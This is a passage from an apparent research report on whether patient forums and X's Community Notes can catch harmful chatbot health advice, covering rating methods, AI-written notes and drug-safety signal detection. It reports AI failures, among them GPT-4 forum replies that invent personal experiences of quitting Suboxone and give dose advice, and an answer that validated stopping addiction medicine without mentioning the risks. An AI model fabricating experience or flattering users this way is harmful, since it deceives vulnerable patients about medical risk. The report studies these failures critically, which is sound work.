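A good note can therefore fail to appear just because too few people have rated it. With the same proportions, Note B would need 36 ratings, and even a note that everyone found helpful would need 12.

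### Whether the notes are right and change minds

The best evidence on medical accuracy comes from a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, led by Matthew Allen and published in *JAMA*. Medical professionals judged 98% of the notes accurate, Laprevotte reports. This is impressive for a system that requires no medical training, although vaccines were a favourable subject because many authorities had already published answers to common false claims. Contributors frequently rely on professional fact-checks when they write notes, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), so experts deserve some of the credit for the crowd's accuracy.

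A high accuracy rate also doesn't measure how many good notes readers never see. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) examined this in *The trust-consensus paradox*, written for ISD, an organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. They reviewed the 25 proposed notes with the most votes in a set about the 2024 US elections. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but only two had appeared.

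To test whether notes change what people believe, Wojcik and colleagues showed Twitter users misleading tweets, with or without a note, and asked whether they agreed with each tweet's main claim. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the bridging method were 41% less likely to agree than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the old 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%. However, Wojcik and colleagues used this survey to choose between several methods, and the method that scores best in such a comparison often does so partly by chance. When they tested the chosen method on new notes in April 2022, the reduction was 26%. That survey did not include notes chosen by the old rule, so it is unclear how much of the bridging method's advantage was real.

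In the same survey, the researchers found no clear effect when they asked whether a tweet was accurate instead of whether people agreed with its claim. They suspect that some people accept that the claim is wrong but still feel the tweet expresses a larger truth. Someone who has shown a chatbot's answer to a forum might likewise accept that one detail was wrong and still follow the rest of the advice.

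### What a note does to a post

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of notes on real posts. The study followed 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note between March and June 2023. A note became visible on 6,757 of them. The study compared each of these with a weighted combination of posts whose notes never appeared, with weights chosen so that the combined history of views, likes, replies and reposts matched that of the noted post until its note became visible. The difference after that moment is an estimate of the note's effect. As a check, the study repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier and found no effect during that hour, as expected, since no note was visible yet.

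Once a note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts than it otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only 11.6%, because about three-quarters of the expected reposts had happened before the note appeared. Without a note, the average post would have had an estimated 2,234 reposts, about 1,670 of them before the note and 560 after. With the note, it had 259 fewer, for a total of 1,975.

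Notes that appeared sooner had a much larger effect:

| Time from post to visible note | Fewer reposts after the note | Fewer reposts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts that get a note quickly may differ from others in ways that also affect how they spread, so speed may not explain the whole pattern.

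Views fell by less, 13.5% after the note and 5.5% overall. For health advice, views matter more than reposts, because someone can act on a post without sharing it. But the fall in views understates the benefit, because people who see the post with its note have been warned. Those who saw the post before the note appeared may never return to it and see the warning.

### Few notes appear, and most are late

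Laprevotte counted 857,256 notes that contributors proposed on X between November 2025 and August 2026, of which X published 91,670, or 10.7%. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) cites an earlier figure of about 11.5%. Laprevotte also reports that Meta, which runs its own version of the system, told its Oversight Board that it had published only 6%. Most of the effort therefore goes into text that the public never sees. These figures don't measure how many good corrections were missed, because many of the unpublished notes presumably deserved to fail. The notes that X published had a median of 57 ratings.

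Estimates of how long a note takes to appear vary with the period studied and the kind of average used. De la Fuente and colleagues found a median of 15.6 hours between a post and its note becoming visible in the year to March 2025. Laprevotte cites an average of 26 hours, which is higher because a few very slow notes raise the average.

Crowd correction is harder during crises. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck the United States in autumn 2024, de la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 high-engagement posts that made false or harmful claims about the storms and had more than 111 million views in total. Some of the claims could have put people in danger by encouraging them to refuse help from relief agencies or ignore their orders. Only five of the posts had a visible note. These notes took 46 hours on average to appear, but that average is very rough because there were so few of them.

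Of the 45 hurricane posts without a visible note, about half had at least one proposed note that had not received enough helpful ratings. Nobody had proposed a note on the others. In a second sample of 50 posts, which made false claims about the identity of the man who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, just over 20% had a visible note. Only about 15% of the rest had a proposed note, so most of them went uncorrected because nobody had written one.

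### Why effective notes can have little total effect

A correction that nearly halves further sharing of a post can barely affect the overall spread of false claims if few misleading posts get notes and those notes arrive late. Suppose 1,000 misleading posts would each get 2,234 reposts without a note, the average that Slaughter and colleagues estimated. If notes appear on 10% of them and prevent 259 reposts each, they prevent 25,900 out of about 2.2 million, or 1.2%. If every note arrived within 12 hours and cut reposts by 24.9%, the total reduction would still be only 2.5%. Notes on every post at the present speed would prevent 11.6%. The real reduction could be higher than 1.2% if contributors concentrate on the posts that spread furthest.

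This fits with *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, which compared engagement before and after the system's public release. The study found many more fact-checks but no evidence that engagement with misleading posts had fallen significantly, and suggested that notes came too late for the early stage when posts spread fastest. This does not contradict Slaughter and colleagues, who looked only at posts that received a note.

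Showing notes more readily would help, but it has a drawback. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that passed every other test in his reconstruction of X's main model but scored below the required 0.40. About a third would have passed if they had received enough further ratings of the same quality. Among the older notes in that third, 44% had received no more ratings from established contributors after their first day because people had stopped looking at the posts.

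He proposes publishing a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for five notes that X has already published. His rule compares eight measures, including the weight of support and opposition on each side of the viewpoint divide. In a replay of past ratings, it added 35,945 notes, an increase of 39%. Randomly chosen raters rated these notes helpful 86% of the time, compared with 91% for the notes that X itself published. The rule also made one kind of manipulation easier, because five coordinated accounts could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, up from 4.0%.

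People also already manipulate ratings to hide notes. Columbia Journalism Review reports that one influencer asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of his or her Telegram channel to mark a note as unhelpful. The note corrected a claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin B shots. It had become visible after about three hours, and lost its helpful status about a day after the appeal. In Laprevotte's simulations, under X's rules, a single established account could suppress 24% of the notes it targeted. A few hostile ratings are enough to remove a note that is close to the threshold.

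### Why a chatbot's answer is harder to correct

Everyone who sees a post on X sees the same words, so one note can serve them all. A chatbot's wording depends on what a person asked, and usually only that person reads the answer, so nobody else can request a note if it is wrong.

Late correction is also less useful for a private answer than for a public post. A post can spread for days, so a late note can still help some readers. A private answer has most of its effect in the first few minutes, when the person reads it and decides what to do. A note that arrived 15 hours later would reach them only if they returned to the conversation or the company messaged them.

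A shortage of ratings is another obstacle. The original method ignored notes with fewer than five ratings and people who had rated fewer than ten notes, because it could not estimate their values reliably. Most threads in a patient forum would be unlikely to get the dozens of ratings that Note B needed, and House086 had only about 17 AI threads a month. Each of those threads concerned a different patient, so the forum could not simply have pooled its members' judgments across threads.

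### Agreement is not medical correctness

Bridging-based ranking tests whether people who usually disagree both find a note helpful, not whether the note is medically correct. In the study of vaccine notes, most notes that passed this test were accurate, perhaps because raters could check the sources. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites research in which the odds of a helpful rating were 2.33 times higher for notes that linked to an outside source. It also cites a finding that crowds' judgments of credibility match those of journalism experts more closely than those of science experts. Crowds may therefore be better at recognising a well-sourced claim than a medically sound one.

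The viewpoint factor represents whatever division best explains the ratings. On X this is largely political, but in a patient group it could be trust in conventional medicine. Suppose half the members of a cancer forum trust their doctors and half prefer natural remedies. Someone writes a correct note warning that a herbal product interferes with chemotherapy. All 20 raters who trust their doctors find the note helpful, and none of the 20 who prefer natural remedies do. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, the note would score 0.16 and never appear. The most dangerous advice might be the hardest to correct, because people disagree about it most strongly.

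The opposite error, showing a misleading note, is also possible because bridging protects against a bias that only one side holds but not against a gap in knowledge that both sides share. For example, GPT-4o's answer about sciatica in pregnancy left out the possibility of early labour. If a note said that the recommended stretches were safe and worked well, and 80% of raters on both sides agreed because stretching had helped them, the note would score 0.41 and appear.

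The method could also reduce the influence of the few raters who are better informed than the rest. The version that Wojcik and colleagues describe counted someone's ratings in the final score only if at least 66% of their earlier ratings had matched the provisional verdict. This rule removes careless and malicious raters, but it could also remove a specialist who often disagrees with a mistaken majority. A person who is nearly always in the minority might well be unreliable on political claims, but on a rare disease they might be the only rater who has read the research.

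### The best case for adapting the method

Many people ask chatbots the same questions, so a delay in adding a note matters much less for a recurring answer than for a post on X. Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong advice to 100 people a day for 60 days, or 6,000 people in all. If a note takes 46 hours to appear, about 190 people get the answer without it, and the other 97% can see the note with the answer. On X, three-quarters of a typical post's reposts came before its note. This hypothetical example assumes that a note appears and that demand is steady. Demand for advice about common symptoms is probably much steadier than interest in a viral post.

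To do this, the company would have to recognise the same mistake in differently worded answers. X already does something simpler. Slaughter and colleagues report that it automatically attaches notes to posts that share an image or link with a post that already has a note. Medical claims would be harder to match because the same sentence can be safe for one person and dangerous for another, as with Gemini's advice to eat potassium-rich foods.

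That difficulty may also be the best reason to try. A note can add a missing condition, such as "check with your doctor first if you have kidney disease", without declaring the answer false. If one member of a kidney group wrote this note and others approved it, the company could show it to everyone who asked about potassium, including people who would never visit such a group.

Public AI replies need less adaptation because all their readers see the same text. Reddit Answers displayed such replies beneath posts, and moderators complained that they had no way to flag bad ones. On X, contributors can propose a note on any post, which would include a chatbot's public reply or a user's screenshot of a private answer. A note correcting a screenshot would help other readers but would not change what the chatbot told the next person who asked.

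Community Notes also asks people directly for a judgment, which ordinary forums seldom do. Most House086 threads contained no comment on the AI, even though some members probably had an opinion about its answer. A rating button would let them express it without starting an argument. X shows some notes to users at random, so it relies less on people who sought out a topic because they felt strongly about it. A forum could similarly invite a few members to check each AI answer posted. DeVos and colleagues found that people notice many algorithmic faults when asked to look.

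For medical questions, it would make sense to look for agreement between people with different kinds of knowledge instead of different politics. A note about a drug's side effects might need helpful ratings from both patients who have taken the drug and pharmacists. Patients know what living with the treatment is like, while pharmacists know about interactions that few patients have encountered, so the two groups are less likely to make the same mistake. This would keep the idea of bridging but change the method, because X's software infers its groups from ratings, not from qualifications. Someone would have to recruit enough pharmacists and verify their credentials.

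Crowds on Community Notes already judge AI-written text on a large scale, though the text is corrections rather than advice. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed letting both people and AI systems write notes while only people decide which ones to show. X began allowing AI-written notes in July 2025, and according to Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote half of all visible notes in early May 2026. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which people give feedback on notes that an AI has drafted. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) studies this feature.

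These arrangements show that volunteers will rate AI text, but their ratings measure whether a note seems helpful. A trial with chatbot answers would need a separate check by clinicians, like the one Allen and colleagues carried out on vaccine notes. The check would have to cover notes that failed as well as those that passed, because withholding a correct warning could do more harm than showing a slightly inaccurate one.

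## Does AI weaken the communities that check it?

A community can check a chatbot's advice only if people still bring questions to it, other people answer them, and those answering haven't all asked the same chatbot. AI could undermine each of these conditions. So far it has probably done the most damage at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Reddit has held up much better. On Community Notes, AI now writes most of the corrections that readers see, and raters seem to like them.

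### Whether people still ask each other

*The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports that new questions on Stack Overflow fell 76.5%, from 108,563 in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 25,566 in December 2024. The paper suggests that AI sped up an existing decline, and points to layoffs at the site's parent company. But those layoffs came in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, so they are weak evidence that the decline had an earlier cause.

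The site also lost answers from its most experienced members. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) found that people who regularly answered questions wrote substantially fewer answers after ChatGPT's release. People who mainly asked questions posted fewer of them. Their average number of answers rose, but partly because those who stopped answering had written few answers each. Among the askers who also answered, 4,506 stopped answering and only 611 started, while the 2,802 who continued wrote about as much as before.

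Posting in Reddit's advice communities did not collapse after ChatGPT's release. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 advice communities, including r/AskDocs and r/legaladvice, with 90 hobby communities such as r/knitting. Hobbyists mostly share projects and photos, which a chatbot cannot easily replace, so the comparison removes the effect of changes across Reddit as a whole. Between December 2022 and May 2023, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, compared with the same months a year earlier. The result rules out a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

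Earlier studies estimated falls in activity of 25% and 14% on Stack Overflow and 8.3% in a set of Reddit advice communities, while two others found no decline. To see why they disagreed, Ibrahim and Zaki repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because different kinds of community were already growing or shrinking at different rates. Posts in communities for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, fell by 18.3% after ChatGPT's release, but these communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year. This makes the smaller estimates doubtful. Stack Overflow's loss is harder to dismiss, since the number of questions there roughly halved each year.

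The Reddit result has limits too. The main comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots than now. Later figures are harder to interpret because Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and introduced AI summaries in its search results that May. The estimate also pools r/AskDocs with communities about law, money and computers, so a fall in medical questions could go unnoticed.

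AI could plausibly weaken health communities or leave them intact. People who want recognition from someone with the same illness can't get it from a chatbot, which should protect patient groups. But people might take their most embarrassing questions to a chatbot first, because no one there will judge them. Ibrahim and Zaki could not settle the question, because trends in advice communities and emotional support communities were already diverging before ChatGPT.

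Post counts also don't measure whether knowledgeable members are still reading the posts. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 people get the same wrong answer. If enough veterans left to halve the share of posts that peers challenge, but the same number of people kept posting, the expected number of corrections would fall from 3 to 1.5, and the chance that the company received any report would fall from 26% to 14%.

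### Replies written by a chatbot

Activity could also hold steady while AI writes more of the posts and comments. Ibrahim and Zaki ran AI-text detectors on 274,411 posts and 223,775 comments, comparing 2021–22 with 2024–25. The share of AI-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby ones, but the share of AI-written comments did not rise more in advice communities. The comment result is reassuring, though the method would miss an increase in AI comments that was equal in both kinds of community.

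Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, examined what AI replies might do to a support group. They took 17,341 requests for help from five subreddits used by people recovering from opioid addiction, all posted before ChatGPT's release, and had GPT-4 answer them. They then listed the norms for replies in such groups, using the subreddits' written rules, 61 research papers, and a comparison of upvoted and downvoted comments. A second model, Llama 3, judged whether each reply followed each norm. Three researchers with clinical expertise also looked for risks in a sample of 50 replies.

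GPT-4's replies followed many of the norms. Llama 3 classified 75% of the replies as validating the person's struggles or achievements and 60% as offering hope. But 35% broke the norm against prescriptive advice, for example by recommending a dose, and about 40% did not match what the person needed. Only 5% cited a source, usually a vague one.

The experts found that a reply could follow a norm and still be harmful. When someone wanted to stop taking their addiction medicine, GPT-4 told them their feelings were "completely valid" and did not mention the risks. The experts thought a good peer would have gently asked why. In other cases GPT-4 validated too little. Someone who was upset with their clinic got one sympathetic sentence, followed by a list of ways to appeal, some of which sent them back to the same clinic. The norm against giving orders also led GPT-4 to hedge when a person seemed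 to need urgent medical care.

The norm of sharing personal experience caused the most troubling replies. About 30% of GPT-4's replies followed it, necessarily with made-up experiences. One reply described having quit Suboxone, a medicine for opioid addiction. Another described taking a starting dose of 2 mg that was too high, and recommended a lower one.

A patient group would find it unusually hard to check a reply that describes the experience of a patient who doesn't exist. Members of House086, for example, judged advice by the experience behind it.

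The study shows what GPT-4 would write but does not measure how often such replies appear in real threads. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its replies depended partly on the researchers' prompt. No forum members saw the replies, and some might well have challenged the dose advice if they had.

### What moderators can enforce

Reddit mostly leaves communities to make their own rules about AI. One of the five subreddits, r/Suboxone, encourages people to disclose when they have used it. Mittal and colleagues consider bans and compulsory disclosure rigid and impractical. They suggest that moderators label certain posts to discourage AI replies, especially posts that ask for personal experience or involve high risks. They also suggest that moderators check replies for tone and advice that don't suit the person, not just for false information.

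A rule about AI text works only as well as moderators can recognise such text, and there is little direct evidence of how well they can. The title of Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman's study of Reddit moderation, *'There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing'*, suggests that moderators may overlook much of it. In the authorship experiment by Shulman and colleagues, ordinary readers often guessed wrong.

Moderators cannot easily rely on software to detect AI comments. Ibrahim and Zaki found that one of their detectors could not reliably separate AI comments from human ones. They also had to exclude texts under 200 characters, and they note that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers. They could work around these weaknesses because they needed only the average change across thousands of texts, but a moderator has to judge individual comments.

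A forum that uses a detector to find AI comments can flag more human comments than AI ones. Suppose a chatbot wrote 30 of a forum's 1,000 comments, and the detector catches 80% of AI comments but wrongly flags 5% of human ones. It would flag 24 AI comments and about 49 human ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged comments would be human. Members of other question-and-answer sites have complained that moderators wrongly deleted their answers under AI rules, according to *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*. A patient who is falsely accused of posting AI text may not come back, and the group would lose one of the people it needs to check AI advice.

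### When reviewers make the same mistake

Even when people write every reply, their judgments may not be independent. Chatbots learn partly from text that people post online, so they can pick up a community's mistakes and repeat them in more authoritative prose. Reddit Answers did this openly when it recommended kratom based on a user's post. Members may also ask a chatbot before they reply. If someone posts an answer from ChatGPT and three others check it with ChatGPT, all four opinions may come from the same source.

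Some people who correct others consult chatbots. In a study of Community Notes by Li and Bakker (2026), *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2.6% of human-written notes cited an answer from Grok, X's chatbot. The share of notes whose writers used a chatbot is probably higher, since they don't have to mention it.

A group of reviewers is less likely to catch a dangerous answer when its members all make the same mistakes. Suppose five people review such an answer, and each has a 60% chance of noticing the danger. If they judge independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the group catches it about 99% of the time. If all five rely on the same chatbot and accept its assessment, they either all notice the danger or all miss it, so the group catches it 60% of the time, as often as one person would.

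Real groups probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If all five share one judgment in a fraction *c* of cases and judge independently in the rest, the chance that they all miss the danger is:

*c* × 0.4 + (1 − *c*) × 0.4⁵

| Cases in which all five share one judgment | Chance that someone notices | Equivalent number of independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 5 |
| 20% | 91% | 2.7 |
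| 50% | 79% | 1.7 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.2 |
| All | 60% | 1 |

Most of the benefit of having several reviewers disappears well before their judgments become identical. When five reviewers share a judgment in half of cases, they are equivalent to fewer than two independent reviewers.

Shared mistakes also make agreement look more convincing than it is. Suppose one answer in ten is dangerous, and each reviewer misses 40% of dangerous answers but never objects to a safe one. If five independent reviewers all approve an answer, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.1%, but if the five share one judgment, it is still 4.3%. A reader of the thread sees five approvals either way and cannot tell which figure applies.

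The same problem could affect bridging-based ranking. If raters on both sides ask the same chatbot about a medical claim, they may agree because they received the same answer.

However, different models do not always make the same mistakes. Gemini, for instance, helped Allan Brooks see that ChatGPT had misled him. A second chatbot can therefore be a useful check, particularly if the person doesn't reveal the first one's answer. It is not known how often members of a typical patient group rely on the same model.

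### AI writers on Community Notes

Community Notes provides the best evidence that AI can strengthen volunteer checking. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), published by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, analysed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to the public | 18.0% | 8.9% |
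| Helpful, among notes that reached a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used per note shown | 304 | 908 |
| Median time from writing to a verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |

AI notes did much better than human notes on every measure except speed, where the difference could have been due to chance. But the two sets of notes are not directly comparable, because AI accounts could write only about posts they classed as misleading, while about 18% of human notes argued that a post was not misleading. The two groups also chose different subjects.

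Li and Bakker dealt with this by running their own AI writer for three months and comparing its notes with human notes on the same posts. The AI wrote 1,614 notes, people wrote 1,332, and more than 42,000 raters judged them. X published 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, the reverse of what Purnell found. Timing probably explains much of this. X let the AI see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so when a post had both kinds of note, the human one came first 66% of the time. The AI notes then received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and having fewer ratings lowered their scores.

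Once Li and Bakker allowed for this, AI notes scored about 10 percentage points higher than human notes among politically moderate raters, with a smaller advantage among raters at the extremes. The advantage was particularly clear for health and medicine, where authoritative sources are plentiful. But the difference was small when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. These raters gave both notes the same rating 71% of the time and preferred the AI note in 54% of the remaining cases.

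Both studies measured what raters thought of the notes and did not have experts check whether the notes were true. Raters who found fault with a note were about equally likely to call it incorrect whether an AI or a human wrote it. Raters gave AI notes more credit for good sources and neutral language, which make a note more persuasive whether or not it is correct.

### From 7.4% to more than half

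Purnell found that AI wrote 7.4% of notes. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Both figures can be correct because they cover different periods and count different things.

Purnell counted every proposed note, including the large majority that the public never saw. AI notes passed more often, so AI's share of visible notes was higher, at 13.9%. The same gap appeared in January 2026, when AI wrote 9.9% of all notes proposed that month but about 18% of those shown in its first few weeks, according to Indicator.

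The rest of the gap comes from growth in AI-written notes. The seven-month average includes September 2025, when AI accounts wrote only 93 notes. By March they were writing 12.7% of all notes, and their output then rose much faster.

Most of that later output came from X itself. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's own AI system, the Community Writer. *Briefing* (DiResta, 2026) reports that six accounts run by this system wrote more than 90% of all AI notes in September 2026. In May, Indicator had described the people behind the leading bots as hobbyists and researchers, because X's role was not yet clear.

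| Period | AI writers counted | Share of proposed notes | Share of visible notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | All | 7.4% | 13.9% | Purnell |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Top eight | Not reported | 50.3% | Indicator |
| June 2026 | X's Community Writer | 41% | 52% | Miller and colleagues |
| September 2026 | X's Community Writer | Not reported | 55% | DiResta |

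### More corrections from fewer authors

Readers have gained a good deal from AI writers. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X, report that the daily number of visible notes grew by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. In June 2026, 42% of posts with a visible note had notes only from AI, so many of these posts might otherwise have had no correction. The Community Writer also starts sooner than the AI that Li and Bakker tested, because X now gives successful AI writers access to posts that few users have flagged. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note that stayed up, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, and early notes prevent far more sharing than later ones.

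The drawback is that one company's models now write most of the corrections. Two versions of Grok draft the notes, and other Grok models screen out drafts that seem likely to fail. If Grok has learned a false medical claim, it could put the claim in a note and then approve the note, like the five reviewers who all ask the same chatbot. A change to Grok could also affect more than half of the notes readers see. When Purnell warned about dependence on a few operators, AI accounts wrote less than a seventh of visible notes.

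X has some safeguards against this. Raters can see that an AI wrote a note, the Community Writer's code is public, and the company says its writer faces the same quotas as anyone else's. DiResta argues that X still has an advantage, because an outsider would have to pay for Grok and for data that X's engineers get free. She found that about 9% of the Community Writer's notes succeed, counting deleted ones. That rate is similar to those of other leading bots and lower than those of some of the most prolific human writers, so the Community Writer seems to dominate more through volume than quality.

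Software removes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but the software could also remove a correct warning because the first few raters disliked it, before anyone with relevant expertise had seen it.

AI might also discourage people from writing notes. Indicator found that contributors were 5% more likely to write again if X published their first note, so some volunteers could stop writing if X publishes a bot's note instead of theirs. Indicator also reports on another study, which found that people proposed substantially fewer notes after X introduced Grok but could not show that Grok was the cause. In Purnell's data, however, human output rose from about 60,000 notes in September 2025 to 69,000 in February 2026. AI was adding to human work at that point, but it was also writing far fewer notes than it does now.

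### What human raters still contribute

Human raters are good at recognising when a correction is unnecessary. "Note not needed" was the most common complaint about AI notes in Purnell's data, appearing in 51% of unfavourable ratings, compared with 42% for human notes. AI writers fact-checked jokes, and one accurately reported a public figure's location when the post was about what had happened at a conference. Similarly, a patient who writes on a health forum that chemotherapy is "killing me" may want sympathy, and an accurate paragraph about survival rates would be a poor reply.

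People also notice when the main point of an AI draft is wrong. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* examined 19,146 versions of notes that an AI drafted and revised using human suggestions. It found that notes improved most when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim, especially if an active contributor made it. But X showed these collaborative notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people took part.

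Across the whole system, about 88% of notes lack enough ratings for a verdict, and DiResta reports that this share has barely changed in three years. AI can produce drafts almost without limit, but at least several people must read each one. The Community Writer produced 52% of visible notes in June with only 22% of ratings, so it used raters' attention more efficiently but did not increase it.

AI writers also draw on human knowledge. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes building an AI writer for election rumours. Many government websites blocked it, and it couldn't read explanations that officials had posted on social media, so it often had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the facts. A health bot would have less trouble finding official guidance on a common drug, but it could look up what patients have learned by comparing their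 experiences only if they had written it down. Patients will write less of this down if they take their questions to chatbots instead.

Most patient forums lack the protections that make AI writing work on X. Community Notes labels AI text, limits how much each account can submit, and publishes nothing without raters' approval. A chatbot's reply on a forum appears immediately, often under a member's name. A forum could come closest to these protections by holding AI replies until several members had read them, and asking those members to decide whether to approve them before consulting a chatbot themselves.

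## Can forum posts give early warning of AI failures?

A thread in which nobody corrects a chatbot's mistake may still be useful when read alongside thousands of others. One post about a strange answer proves little, but fifty similar posts in a week could point a company to a fault its own tests missed. Researchers have searched posts for this kind of warning longest in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs for harms after they reach the market. They have become much better at finding mentions of side effects, but the evidence that posts give earlier warning than formal reports is still mixed.

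### How counting reports can reveal a side effect

Drug safety researchers look for safety signals, which are patterns in reports that suggest a harm without proving it. They often don't know how many people took a drug, so they can't work out what share of patients had a side effect. Instead they use disproportionality analysis, which compares how often a side effect appears in reports about one drug and in reports about other drugs.

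Suppose a database holds 10,200 reports, of which 200 are about a new drug:

| | Mention hair loss | Don't mention hair loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 250 | 9,750 | 10,000 |

Hair loss appears in 20 of 200 reports about the new drug, or 10%, and in 250 of 10,000 reports about other drugs, or 2.5%. Dividing the first share by the second gives the proportional reporting ratio:

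(20 ÷ 200) ÷ (250 ÷ 10,000) = 0.10 ÷ 0.025 = 4

One common rule counts this as a signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a chi-squared statistic is at least 4. *Web-Based Signal Detection Using Medical Forums Data in France* (Kürzinger, Schück and colleagues, 2018) used this rule among others. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts depart from what we would expect if the drug and the side effect were unrelated. Here it is about 43, so hair loss easily qualifies.

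The ratio stays at 4 if twice as many people take the new drug and every number in its row doubles. This makes the ratio useful when nobody knows how many patients take the drug. But a ratio of 4 doesn't mean the drug makes hair loss four times as likely. If the drug had few other side effects, hair loss would make up a large share of its reports even if it were rare.

Signals are also very common. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* counted 1,203,070 of them at the end of 2025 in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of formal reports, using a rule that required at least five reports. That was 16% of all drug-event pairs in the database, and somebody still has to decide which signals to investigate.

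### A poor result on Twitter and Facebook

The best-known test of this method on social media came from WEB-RADR, a European project of regulators, academics and drug companies. For *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection*, Caster, Dietrich and colleagues (2018) collected millions of Twitter and Facebook posts about 75 drugs from March 2012 to March 2015 to test whether they would have revealed side effects that later turned out to matter.

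Caster and colleagues used two lists of side effects. One contained 200 safety signals that the project had validated, and the other contained 62 changes to the safety information on US drug labels. Each item had an index date, which roughly marks its official recognition. A method gave early warning if it flagged the drug and the side effect before that date. They also ran the same methods on VigiBase for comparison.

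| Reference set | Posts collected | Detected early on Twitter and Facebook, at best | Detected early in VigiBase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 validated safety signals | 4.3 million | 31 (16%) | 66 (33%) |
| 62 US label changes | 2.0 million | 4 (6%) | 17 (27%) |

The 16% may overstate how well social media gives early warning. Caster and colleagues also measured how well each method separated real side effects from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Twitter and Facebook scored between 0.47 and 0.53, while VigiBase scored between 0.55 and 0.69. A method that flags pairs at random will flag some of the real ones early, so the 31 successes are weak evidence that the posts contained a usable warning.

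VigiBase was better but still missed about two-thirds of the known problems. Formal reports are also incomplete. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* cites an estimate that 78% to 99% of adverse drug events in France went unreported from 1997 to 2002. Forum posts could therefore be worth reading even if they are the weaker source, provided they reveal problems that formal reports miss.

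WEB-RADR's software probably made the posts look less informative than they were. It relied mainly on matching strings of text. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Golder, O'Connor and colleagues, 2024) calls this method extremely basic even for its time. Software that searches for the word "fatigue" will miss a post saying that a tablet "wiped me out for days". Golder and colleagues reviewed 60 studies that compared social media with another source, and 47 supported using it as a supplement. Nine found some side effects earlier on social media, while three concluded that routine monitoring would not help. The review did not grade the studies' quality, and researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results.

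Patient forums may be a better source than general social media. Kürzinger and colleagues, several of whom worked for the drug company Sanofi, searched French patient forums for three drugs: a type of insulin, a multiple sclerosis treatment and a sleeping pill. Among pairs that appeared in both the forums and VigiBase, they found 29% to 51% of the VigiBase signals in the forums, depending on the rule they used. Up to 38% (12 of 32) of the signals found in both sources appeared first in the forums.

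That 38% is the best result from eight rules, and the other seven gave between 21% and 33%. The study also used VigiBase as its reference standard, so it measured agreement between two sets of reports, not whether the drugs caused the effects. Most signals that appeared earlier in VigiBase were about serious events, probably because those patients had seen a doctor who reported them. The forums sometimes gave earlier notice of complaints such as stress and hunger. This pattern suggests that forums may not be the first to reveal the most dangerous AI advice, although doctors don't routinely report chatbots the way they report drug side effects.

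### What language models have improved

Language models can recognise symptoms that patients describe in their own words. *Self-Reported Side Effects of Semaglutide and Tirzepatide in Online Communities* (Sehgal, Tronieri and colleagues, 2026) used them to study 410,198 Reddit posts about these two GLP-1 drugs, which are widely used for diabetes and weight loss. One OpenAI model picked out the posts whose writers said they were taking either drug, a total of 172,679 posts by 67,008 people. A second model identified the side effects in those posts and translated them into the standard medical terms that regulators use.

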